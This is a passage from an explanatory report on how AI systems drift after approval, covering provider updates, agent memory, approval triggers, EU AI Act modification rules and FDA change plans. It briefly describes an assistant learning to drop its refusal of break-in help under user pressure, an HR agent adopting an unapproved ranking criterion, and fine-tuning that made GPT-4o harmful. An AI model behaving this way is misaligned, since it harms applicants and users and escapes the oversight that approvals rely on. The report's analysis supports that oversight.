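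- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Two departments of one company could therefore have used the same model in the same week and had different experiences, depending on how they accessed it.

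Even Anthropic took a while to find the causes. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first they were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a drop of 3 per cent, on one test, only after it had removed individual lines from the system prompt and run a broader set of tests. An employer with a few dozen users would hardly have noticed a drop of that size.

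Deployers can make larger changes of this kind themselves. If an administrator connects a chat assistant to the personnel files, the model's weights stay the same, but a manager can now ask it who was often ill on Mondays. Telekom's criteria for updates would cover this change, but they probably wouldn't cover a new sentence in the provider's instructions.

### Memories and models that keep learning

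A chat program's weights usually remain frozen during use, although many people assume that it learns from whatever they tell it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising an answer has no effect on the weights. The provider may collect the feedback and use it to train a later version.

A system with frozen weights can still change through what it stores. It may save a note that a user prefers short answers and insert the note into later conversations, or look up documents that the company has added since approval. Some systems can also revise their own instructions. The deployer can read and delete a stored note or document if the product gives it access. But each user's copy may gradually start to behave differently, so a reviewer who tests a fresh account is not testing the system a colleague has been using for six months.

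Continual learning goes further, because the weights change as people use the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical programming assistant that refuses to help with break-ins. Users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the system learns from what satisfies its users, it may learn to give way whenever someone objects. This can happen without an attack or a decision to loosen the rule, and developers can't simply delete what the system has learned, because it is spread across the weights. The test results from before the launch then no longer describe the model in use.

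In January 2026 the initiative wrote that large-scale continual learning had not yet reached the leading models. Cursor's method is a step in that direction, although its model learns between releases and the company tests each version before release. If a model changed its weights after every conversation, its developer would have no such pause for testing.

### How an agent drifts while it runs

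An AI agent plans a task, uses tools such as email or databases, and carries out many steps with little human involvement. After each step, it adds the result to its working text and uses that text to decide what to do next. An early misunderstanding can therefore influence everything that follows. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes that arise during operation, and lists the working text, accumulated memories and reactions to feedback among the ways agents adapt.

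Suppose an HR department uses an agent to schedule job interviews. In the first week, a manager praises an applicant for replying within the hour, and the agent saves this as a preference. A few weeks later, it starts offering the best interview times to people who answer quickly, and later it also includes reply times in its summaries for the manager. The agent is now evaluating people by a criterion that nobody approved, which puts applicants who cannot read their email at work at a disadvantage. The provider has not released an update, and the system profile is still entirely accurate.

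An agent can also drift because it loses information. The bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, removing the agent's earlier reasoning at each step after the break. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its previous choices, and users noticed that it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Such faults are harder to find in long tasks, because a short test may end before they appear. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause of the bug.

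To reconstruct what happened, a reviewer would need to know what the agent had read, remembered and done at each step. The model's version number would be of little use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

### When only the users or the data change

A system's results can change even if every part of it is frozen. A model learns from data collected at a certain time and place, and it becomes less reliable as the cases it receives grow less like that data. Specialists call this data drift. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may have learned from CVs that people wrote themselves. Once most applicants use AI to polish their CVs, the program may no longer be able to tell a careful writer from a careless one, even though its weights and instructions have not changed since approval.

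People also find new uses for a system. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This made sycophancy more dangerous than it would have been in a program for writing emails. At work, people might start asking a translation tool how to handle difficult conversations with employees, and the IT department would see only that they were using it more.

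An employer therefore cannot avoid the problem by refusing all updates. The old version may also deteriorate, and no announcement would prompt anyone to check it.

### Why release notes are not enough

The two later faults in Claude Code show how ordinary software differs from a model. The bug that deleted old reasoning was a mistake in program code. Several reviews missed it, but it could be found by reading the code, and a newer model did so when Anthropic later gave it the relevant code. The instruction about shorter answers was easy to understand and contained no mistake, but only measurement revealed its effect on the quality of the code the model wrote.

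A provider of ordinary software can state in a release note that version 5 adds a chart of reply times, and a works council can decide whether it objects. A provider that releases new model weights cannot list every kind of question that the model now answers differently. It knows what it wanted to achieve and which tests it ran, so it could report that the model writes better summaries and makes fewer errors in a certain test. To find other changes, someone has to ask the old and new versions the same questions, several times each because the answers vary. Any change in behaviour that these questions don't touch will remain unknown.

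*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how such changes affect the people who use these systems. Update opacity occurs when even expert users cannot say why the current version gives a different answer from the previous one to the same input. This can happen even when they understood the previous version quite well for practical purposes, having learned from experience when to trust it and where it tended to go wrong. The update may have made that experience misleading.

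For example, a recruiter may have noticed that the ranking program undervalues people who have changed careers, and may routinely move them up the list. An update corrects this error but ranks people with part-time jobs too low. The recruiter still moves career changers up, which now gives them an unfair advantage, and does nothing about the new error. The shortlists may therefore get worse even if the update makes the program more accurate overall.

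Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish several reasons why users lack the knowledge they need. Sometimes nobody recorded the change. Sometimes the record is in technical documentation or with another department, and the user cannot get it in time. Sometimes the user receives it but cannot use it because it is too technical or too long. For example, a recruiter learns nothing useful from an accurate message that overnight training has shifted the model's weights. Notices about every small change would also make the few important ones easy to miss.

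Choi and colleagues make a conceptual argument, illustrated with a medical example, and do not show how often updates mislead people in practice. But they cite earlier research in which updated models made errors on cases that earlier versions had handled correctly, and people who relied on the updated models performed worse as a result.

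## Which changes should require a new approval?

Even a large works council cannot repeat its full review every time an AI system changes, so it needs a trigger, a condition that determines when a change requires a new review. A component trigger applies when someone changes a listed part, such as the model or a data source. A purpose trigger applies when people start using the system for something else. A behaviour trigger applies when the system's results on a set of test cases change by more than an agreed amount.

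This section's example builds on one in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A retail chain buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs in its shops. Suppose the works council approved the tool after a test on 1,000 past applications. In 950 cases, the tool agreed with a panel of experienced recruiters on whether to shortlist the applicant.

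| Change | Component trigger | Purpose trigger | Behaviour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Catches it, if the supplier says so | Misses it | Catches it if the test results shift enough |
| The personnel department retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Catches it if the list includes training data or weights | Misses it | Catches it if the test results shift enough |
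| The department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Catches it only if the list includes settings | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| The department uses the tool for all vacancies, including office jobs | Misses it | Depends on how the approval describes the purpose | Misses it unless the test includes office jobs |
| The department uses the tool to choose employees for promotion | Misses it unless the tool needs a new data source | Catches it | Misses it unless someone writes a new test |
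| Applicants start to polish their CVs with AI | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only with recent applications |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because an administrator can tell whether a part has changed without judging whether the change matters. For the same reason, it sends many harmless changes back for review. A longer list of components catches more changes but produces more false alarms, and no list helps if the supplier retrains the model without telling anyone. Telekom's criteria for uncritical changes can also let a new model through without a review.

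Applying a purpose trigger takes no technical knowledge, but its value depends on how precisely the approval is worded. If the system profile gives the purpose as "support for recruitment", the retailer can extend the tool to almost any vacancy without a review. Using the tool for office jobs would clearly be a change if the purpose is instead given as "ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs by the skills listed in the annex". Even with precise wording, this trigger doesn't detect a decline in the tool's performance if its purpose stays the same.

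Only the behaviour trigger is based on what happens to applicants, whatever the cause. But someone has to prepare the test cases and run them, even when nobody has announced a change. The three triggers work best together. A change of purpose should always go back to the works council. When a component changes, the system should be tested first, and the result should determine whether the council has to review it again.

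### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the supplier replaces the model and the tool again agrees with the panel in 950 of the 1,000 cases. The new version corrects 40 of the old errors but makes 40 new ones. If most of the applicants affected by the new errors have worked part-time, the update has harmed that group even though accuracy is still 95 per cent.

A stricter test counts the newly wrong answers separately. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tried such a test in a simulation of a program that screens a lender's customers and flags suspicious ones for staff. The program has to adapt when the regulator reinterprets a rule. A proposed change may go live only if it clearly reduces the errors it is meant to fix and makes at most 0.5 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. In the retailer's case, the limit would be four applicants out of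 950, so the update with 40 new errors would fail.

The test let through 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on cases that Akhtyamov had held back for checking. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the test with a simple check of whether a change reduced the errors visible in recent cases. This check let through 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs the program was missing more than 10 per cent of the customers it should have flagged by the end.

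The simple check failed because staff reviewed every flagged customer but only 5 per cent of the others, so they noticed the false alarms but hardly any of the misses. A program that flagged fewer people therefore seemed to be improving. Recruiters similarly meet the weak applicants the tool shortlists but not the good ones it leaves out, so the retailer's test must include applicants the tool would reject.

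Akhtyamov used invented data and a simple search program instead of a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how often real AI systems get worse. The simulation also showed two drawbacks of a strict test. In the most difficult version of the task, the 0.5 per cent limit blocked the correct change in half of the runs. When the test cases still had the answers from before the reinterpretation, the test rejected every proposal. If the retailer decides to value career changers more highly, the panel must first mark the 1,000 applications again, or a better tool will look worse.

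A test of this kind examines only the changes that someone submits to it, so it misses cases where a provider alters a hosted model behind an unchanged product. To detect these, Akhtyamov suggests regularly asking the model a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers.

### The AI Act's test

The EU's AI Act classes tools that screen CVs and rank applicants as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is necessary after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

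The definition covers only changes to the system itself after it has gone on the market or into use. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI and the rankings get worse, nobody has modified the tool. The provider still has to monitor how it performs, but worse rankings alone do not require a new assessment.

The change must also be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". A provider that had its plan for yearly retraining reviewed in the first assessment does not need a new assessment each year. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment, and that this choice determines how much work later changes will create and who will have to do it.

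The requirements the system must meet include risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It is less clear when a change affects compliance. Under the definition, the change must actually affect compliance, but Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. On that reading, a provider might have to reassess a ranking tool that treats every applicant exactly as before. The definition should prevail, because recitals help to interpret the law but are not binding by themselves. Even under the definition, a change can presumably affect compliance without causing a violation. Otherwise providers would need a new assessment only for systems they were no longer allowed to sell.

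The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in the documentation, including its context and conditions. A vague description therefore gives a provider the same freedom that a vague system profile gives an employer.

CERRE considers a case in which the retailer's personnel department starts using the tool for promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds an analysis of applicants' videos. This is probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. CERRE treats smaller changes as open questions, and some are easier to answer than others:

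- **Using the tool for all vacancies:** This probably changes the purpose, because the provider had the tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs. A list of skills for shop assistants is a poor guide to accountants.
- **Retraining on the past year's applications:** The purpose stays the same. If the provider did not plan for retraining, the answer depends on whether the new rankings affect compliance, for example by disadvantaging older applicants.
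- **Changing the scoring weights and the cut-off:** The department uses controls that the supplier built for this purpose, so the supplier can hardly claim not to have foreseen it. Extreme settings might be a different matter.
- **Replacing the underlying model:** CERRE assumes that the new model considerably alters the tool's accuracy. This is very likely a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered such replacements.

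The test covers one system at a time, which is a weakness where systems depend on each other. CERRE describes a hospital where one program's risk scores feed into several others. An update improves the scores and stays within the plan its provider announced, but the other programs were set up for the old scores and may now raise alarms too late. The retailer could have the same problem if a second program automatically invites everyone with a score above 70. An update that gives most people higher scores would cause the second program to invite far more applicants, although nobody had changed that program.

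Even a substantial modification does not necessarily require outside review. For recruitment tools, the provider does the new conformity assessment itself. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an independent body. A works council therefore cannot treat the new assessment as a substitute for its own review.

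In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines for applying the test. Nannini and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, the office had published nothing specifically about agents whose behaviour changes during operation.

### When the rules apply, and to whom

The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

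If the supplier first sold the ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it is exempt from the requirements and can keep selling the same type until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares suppliers from reassessing unchanged products, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone or to describe a major redesign as minor. It refers only to design, so it is doubtful whether a new purpose alone would end it.

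Under Article 25, whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the retailer adapts the tool for promotions, it takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose. For instance, a company that uses a general chat system to turn job applications into a ranked shortlist becomes the provider of a recruitment tool, even if it has not changed the chat system.

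After such a change, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information on known weaknesses and access for testing, and that a supplier that refuses can be fined. A supplier avoids the duty if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers of general chat programs will probably say this in their terms of use, and their customers would then have to assess a system without a right to its documentation.

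Responsibility is harder to assign when a purpose changes without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the retailer gives all its employees a general AI assistant. Recruiters first ask it to summarise CVs, then to compare two applicants, and eventually to compare 50. CERRE considers it unclear when such use becomes high-risk, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. That concern is reasonable for the summaries, but when the assistant compares 50 applicants, it does much the same work as the ranking tool without having been through the assessment. An agent with access to the applications and a general instruction to help fill vacancies could make the same transition by itself.

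### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and on which other companies build their products. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as an indicative threshold, that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose a systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others.

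Few companies will reach this threshold by fine-tuning. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original model learned from nine trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the threshold is about three trillion. At 500 tokens each, the 6,000 programming tasks that made GPT-4o give harmful answers to unrelated questions would total three million tokens, or one millionth of the threshold.

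Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Companies can calculate it in advance, though, and the threshold only determines who has the duties of a model provider. A retailer that fine-tunes its ranking tool on a few thousand old applications stays far below the threshold, but may still have made a substantial modification to the tool as a system.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader trigger for models with systemic risk. Providers that sign it submit a safety report to the AI Office explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further training, access to new tools, a different use of the model or a serious incident. If a provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the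 update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

The six-month rule is useful because it does not depend on anyone noticing a change. But the report concerns very large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, and goes to the AI Office. A works council would not learn from the report whether the new model ranks part-time workers lower.

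### Is it still the same system?

A change requires a new assessment when it produces what Recital 128 calls "a new AI system". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act contains an implicit answer to the old philosophical question of when an object that changes piece by piece stops being the same object. The first conformity assessment records what the system is for and what it has to achieve, and monitoring then shows whether it still does so. The system remains the same in law until a substantial modification occurs. In effect, the Act's test is a comparison between the changed system and the documents from its assessment.

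Ferrario illustrates the problem with a hospital program that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds rules to treat older patients more fairly and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is still the same program because its accuracy is stable, but many doctors no longer trust it and want a full reassessment.

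Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its requirements, and the degree to which it meets them. By this standard the hospital has a new program, unless the provider planned the changes in advance. The Act lacks a precise measure of how well a system meets its requirements, so Ferrario recommends more testable descriptions of a system's purpose and standard reports that would allow comparisons over time.

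This proposal's weakness is that it combines accuracy, fairness and other qualities into a single level. If the ranking tool becomes more accurate but less fair, the result depends on how much weight each quality gets, and the supplier and the works council will disagree about that. A works council also needs to know whether the evidence behind its approval still applies, rather than whether the tool is still the same one. The evidence on data protection may still apply when the evidence on discrimination doesn't.

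The comparison with documents also helps with copies of a system. If two regional branches have adjusted the scoring weights differently, a successful test in one branch is only weak evidence that the system works in the other. Ferrario finds no rule in the Act for deciding when two stand-alone high-risk systems in use at the same time count as the same system. An agreement should therefore state whether an approval covers every copy or only those with the same settings.

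Many updates leave a system legally the same but still change what it tells people. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose lower thresholds for telling users about changes that need no new assessment. The retailer might inform its recruiters when an update alters more than 2 per cent of shortlist decisions, and go back to the works council at 5 per cent.

### Two American approaches

US government agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that an agency would need a new official procedure if an update to an AI system effectively amends the rule the system applies, which the paper calls a "material model change". Agencies would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.

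Suppose a public employer's rules require two years of experience, but after an update the ranking tool hardly ever shortlists anyone with less than five. Applicants now face a different rule, although the written one has not changed. Caputo's trigger would cover this even if the supplier called the update routine. The trigger is hard to apply, though, because somebody has to work out from the results which rule the model is applying, and a model may weigh hundreds of features that do not add up to any simple rule.

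The trigger for a new approval also must not be too sensitive, because American procedures can be very slow. Caputo cites a revision of the air quality standard for fine particles that changed one number, took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. If every new model required a similar process, agencies would either stop updating their systems or stop reporting the updates.

American bank regulators have postponed this question for generative and agentic AI. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on how banks should test and monitor the models they use. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators planned to ask for information about how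 banks use them.

The guidance is not enforceable, and banks must still manage the risks it leaves out. But when a bank replaces a statistical credit model, which rarely changes, with a generative one, which may change every month, it no longer has guidance for its model. Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker reason to leave out basic rules on testing new versions, since those rules matter most for systems that change often.

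### Ten small updates

Even a well-chosen trigger can fail if it is applied to each change separately. Suppose that under the retailer's agreement, the ranking tool goes back to the works council only if an update lowers its accuracy by more than one percentage point. The supplier releases ten updates in a year, and each lowers accuracy by exactly one point. No update has crossed the limit, but accuracy has fallen from 95 to 85 per cent, and the tool now misjudges 150 of the 1,000 test applicants instead of 50.

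The remedy is to compare each new version with the one the works council first approved. With the same one-point limit, the second update would trigger a review, because the tool would then be two points below its original accuracy. If this is too strict, the parties could allow a total loss of three points, which the fourth update would exceed.

This comparison is also more reliable, because using the same applications each time makes small losses easier to detect. If the retailer draws a fresh sample of 1,000 applications for every test, chance alone will typically shift the measured accuracy by about 0.7 points. A ten-point loss between two versions would still be unmistakable, but a one-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

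Akhtyamov's rule has this problem too, because it compares each change only with the version it replaces. If each update is allowed to make 0.5 per cent of the correct answers wrong, ten updates can do this to almost 5 per cent of the answers the first version got right. Since each update must also reduce other errors, average accuracy may rise while accuracy for the same group of applicants falls slightly every time.

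The AI Act is ambiguous on this point. Its definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests a fixed starting point. But it also refers to "a change" in the singular, so a provider could argue that each of the ten updates was too small to matter. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider that states 95 per cent will find it difficult to defend a system whose accuracy has fallen to 85 per cent.

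The retailer needs to keep the test applications, the panel's judgements and the first version's answers. It doesn't have to keep the first version running, which may be impossible once the supplier has withdrawn the model. As applicants and jobs change, the retailer should add recent cases and report the results for old and new cases separately. After a re-approval, the parties may agree on a new starting point, but the original figures should stay in the system profile. Otherwise the council could approve a series of small losses, each of which looked acceptable compared with the last.

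Purposes can drift in the same way. Suppose the council first approved the tool for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might then extend it to warehouse jobs, then to office jobs and finally to promotions. Each step would look like a modest extension of the previous one, but using the tool for promotions is plainly different from the use the council first approved.

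## Can future changes be approved in advance?

A regulator or works council can avoid repeated reviews by deciding at the first approval which later changes it will accept and which tests they must pass. A change accepted in this way is a predetermined change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a detailed procedure for such changes.

A device maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a program that reads scans and gets better with more data, this could mean a new application for every retraining. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in 2019 and that Congress authorised such plans in 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device,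 and the FDA decides on both. Plans are optional, and if the maker and the FDA cannot agree on one, the FDA may still authorise the device without it.

Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version listed the same parts.

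### What a plan contains

The description lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and names three suitable kinds. The maker may retrain the model on new data of the same type to improve its performance. It may adapt the program to new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner. It may adapt the program to a group within the approved patient population once the maker has enough data on that group.

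For each change, the maker states how often to expect it, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether all devices will get it or only those in certain hospitals. The device must keep its intended use, so a program that looks for lung disease cannot become one that looks for heart disease. The FDA will consider plans under which a device updates itself, but suggests that makers set clear boundaries for these updates. *AEGIS* reports that, in practice, makers generally keep their models locked after authorisation.

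The protocol then explains how the maker will carry out each change. Suppose a company plans to retrain a program that marks possible tumours on scans. It has to cover four steps:

1. **Data:** how it will collect and label new scans, and how it will keep the test scans away from the people who train the model.
2. **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what prompts a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
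3. **Testing:** which measurements, statistical methods and pass marks it will use, all fixed beforehand.
4. **Release:** how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results in hospitals.

The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. The first comparison reveals gradual losses, and the second reveals a sudden drop, even if the program is still better than it was at the start.

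In the impact assessment, the maker describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests will control those risks, and how the changes affect one another. For example, one change may make the program faster and another may let it read images from a cheaper scanner. Each may be harmless alone, but the faster version may perform poorly on the cheaper scanner's grainier images.

### What happens when an update fails

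If an update misses a pass mark and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the result and may not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, since a failure caused by a damaged data file is not evidence of a fault in the model, but a company under pressure to release an update has a motive to find such a cause.

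A company that still wants to release the update usually needs a new authorisation. If it departs from the plan without one, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

FDA staff illustrated the procedure in a January 2025 webinar with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining for speed as long as the program's sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. In the example, retraining makes the program 20 per cent faster and leaves its accuracy statistically equivalent. The company can release this version without a new application and only has to document the change. If it also wants to change the dose of the drug used with the system, it has to apply again, because the dose isn't in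 the plan.

The company runs these tests itself, and the FDA does not review the results before release. Under Telekom's procedure, a department similarly declares that its own system follows the rules. But the FDA has agreed to the exact tests and pass marks beforehand, whereas a Telekom department can promise "suitable measures" without saying what they are.

### A worked example: 925 or 910 out of 1,000

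Suppose the plan for the tumour program requires a test on 1,000 scans that do show a tumour. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 0.90. If p is the share of tumours detected and n the number of scans, a simple formula for this lower bound is:

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the update detects 925 tumours, the bound is 0.925 − 1.96 × √(0.925 × 0.075 / 1,000), or about 0.909, and the update passes. If it detects 910, the bound is about 0.892 and it fails, even though it detected 91 per cent of the tumours in the test. The margin is needed because a program may, by chance, detect a larger share of tumours in these 1,000 scans than it would in others.

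Statisticians also use other formulas, and near the limit the choice can decide the result. The Wilson formula gives slightly lower bounds here:

| Tumours detected | Simple formula | Wilson formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | 0.909 | 0.907 | Passes |
| 918 | 0.901 | 0.899 | Depends on the formula |
| 910 | 0.892 | 0.891 | Fails |

The plan has to specify the formula because a company that could choose it after seeing the result would have a second chance to pass.

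The number of attempts matters even more. A program that really detects only 90 per cent of tumours has about a 3 per cent chance of passing under the simple formula. If the company tries 20 such versions, each on 1,000 new scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. The approving side therefore also needs to know about the failed attempts. The test also rejects some good updates. A program that really detects 92 per cent of tumours will fail almost four times in ten. The company can reduce this risk only by using more scans or improving the program.

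An update can clearly pass overall and still perform badly for one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans come from patients over 80. The update might detect 855 of the 900 tumours in younger patients, or 95 per cent, but only 70 of the 100 in older ones. It would still pass, with a total of 925. The plan therefore needs separate limits for important groups. It also needs a limit for specificity, because a program that marked every scan as suspicious would detect all 1,000 tumours.

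Repeated training runs can produce very different results, so one successful test is also weak evidence that the next retrained model will pass. Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model should report all the runs, including discarded ones, and how many missed the pass mark. If 59 runs all pass, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 20 fails. Few companies will pay for 59 runs of a large model, so testing every version before release is more realistic for such models.

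### Few devices have a plan

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices it authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent) had a change plan, according to a count in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

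*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent) had a plan. If all 28 were among the 43 in the other study, only 15 of that study's other 626 devices would have had one, so the two studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently. In both studies, a large majority of devices had no plan. Of the 28 plans, 15 were for devices in radiology, where makers can test a new version on stored images.

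Dabek and colleagues also examined the public documents for the 43 plans. These documents described the planned changes for 90 per cent of the plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, a way of notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. The FDA may have received the missing parts without publishing them. But a hospital that wants to know what may change in a device before buying it cannot find all of this information for more than a quarter of these devices.

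Of the documents that described how users would learn of a change, 70 per cent mentioned new labelling or instructions for use. Only 33 per cent mentioned a message in the program, which a busy radiologist is much more likely to see.

The researchers call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a maker has to know its next few improvements before it has sold the first version. A maker that expects few updates may also find it simpler to apply again for each one.

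A plan does not guarantee that anyone will notice when a device needs an update. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A device can therefore get worse for years without violating its plan, unless the maker has committed to monitoring it.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which combines the original model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the program uses only the original model.

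The plan required the new version, like the first, to have a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. It also required the new version to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first on either measure, allowing for chance. The researchers, some of them from IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version detected 34 of these cases and the new one 37, while specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The update therefore passed comfortably, although the test did not show that it was better.

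This is a larger change than retraining the same model, so a plan can cover a new model component if the maker describes it in advance. But a margin of ten points is generous when the old version detects only 41 per cent of patients, because a loss of that size would mean missing about eight of the 34 patients it found. The margin may have been unavoidable, because a test with only 83 positive cases cannot reliably detect much smaller losses.

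Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But if the company also tests every later version on these 300 people, it will increasingly select versions that happen to suit them. The update also did not improve detection in patients whose lungs still worked well; both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases in this group. The approving side has to set separate targets if it wants updates to correct a known weakness.

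### The EU's exemption for systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

Suppose the retailer's ranking tool learns from recruiters' decisions. The provider could specify that the tool may adjust the weight of each listed skill within fixed limits, as long as it still agrees with the expert panel in at least 95 per cent of test cases. Adjustments that meet these conditions would need no new assessment. If the tool began to consider applicants' postcodes, the exemption would not cover that change, because the provider had not described it in advance.

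*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A sentence such as "the tool may improve its rankings by learning from use" would cover almost any change, and an authority could not judge from it whether the tool will still meet the Act's requirements. A provider that relied on such a sentence would take a considerable legal risk, but some will probably try until guidelines or court decisions settle the question.

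The FDA examines a plan before the maker can use it, but the provider of a recruitment tool does its own assessment and may be the only party that has approved the plan when sales begin. A works council should therefore ask for the description of planned changes and decide for itself which ones it accepts.

### How vehicle regulators approve an update process

Under UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates, an authority examines the vehicle maker's procedures for planning, checking, recording and delivering updates, and certifies those procedures for up to three years. It does not need to know what the updates will contain.

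For every update, the maker has to identify which vehicles it is for, check that the new software works with their other systems, and determine whether it affects anything the vehicle's type approval covers. A new map display usually won't affect the approval, so the maker can release it without further approval. An update that changes how the brakes work may affect it, in which case the maker has to get the approval extended or obtain a new one. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

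This solves a problem that the FDA's plans leave open, because the maker does not have to predict its improvements. But the authority can approve a process safely only because other regulations already set requirements for brakes, steering and so on. A certificate for a recruitment tool's update process would be worth much less if nobody had decided how well the tool must treat part-time applicants. The vehicle maker is also the first to judge whether an update affects the approval. This resembles Telekom's sorting of cases into critical and uncritical, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

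A works council could still adopt the time limit. It might consent for three years to an employer's procedure for testing and recording updates, keep its fixed bans in force, and examine a sample of past decisions before renewing that consent.

### An agent that may change only its own instructions

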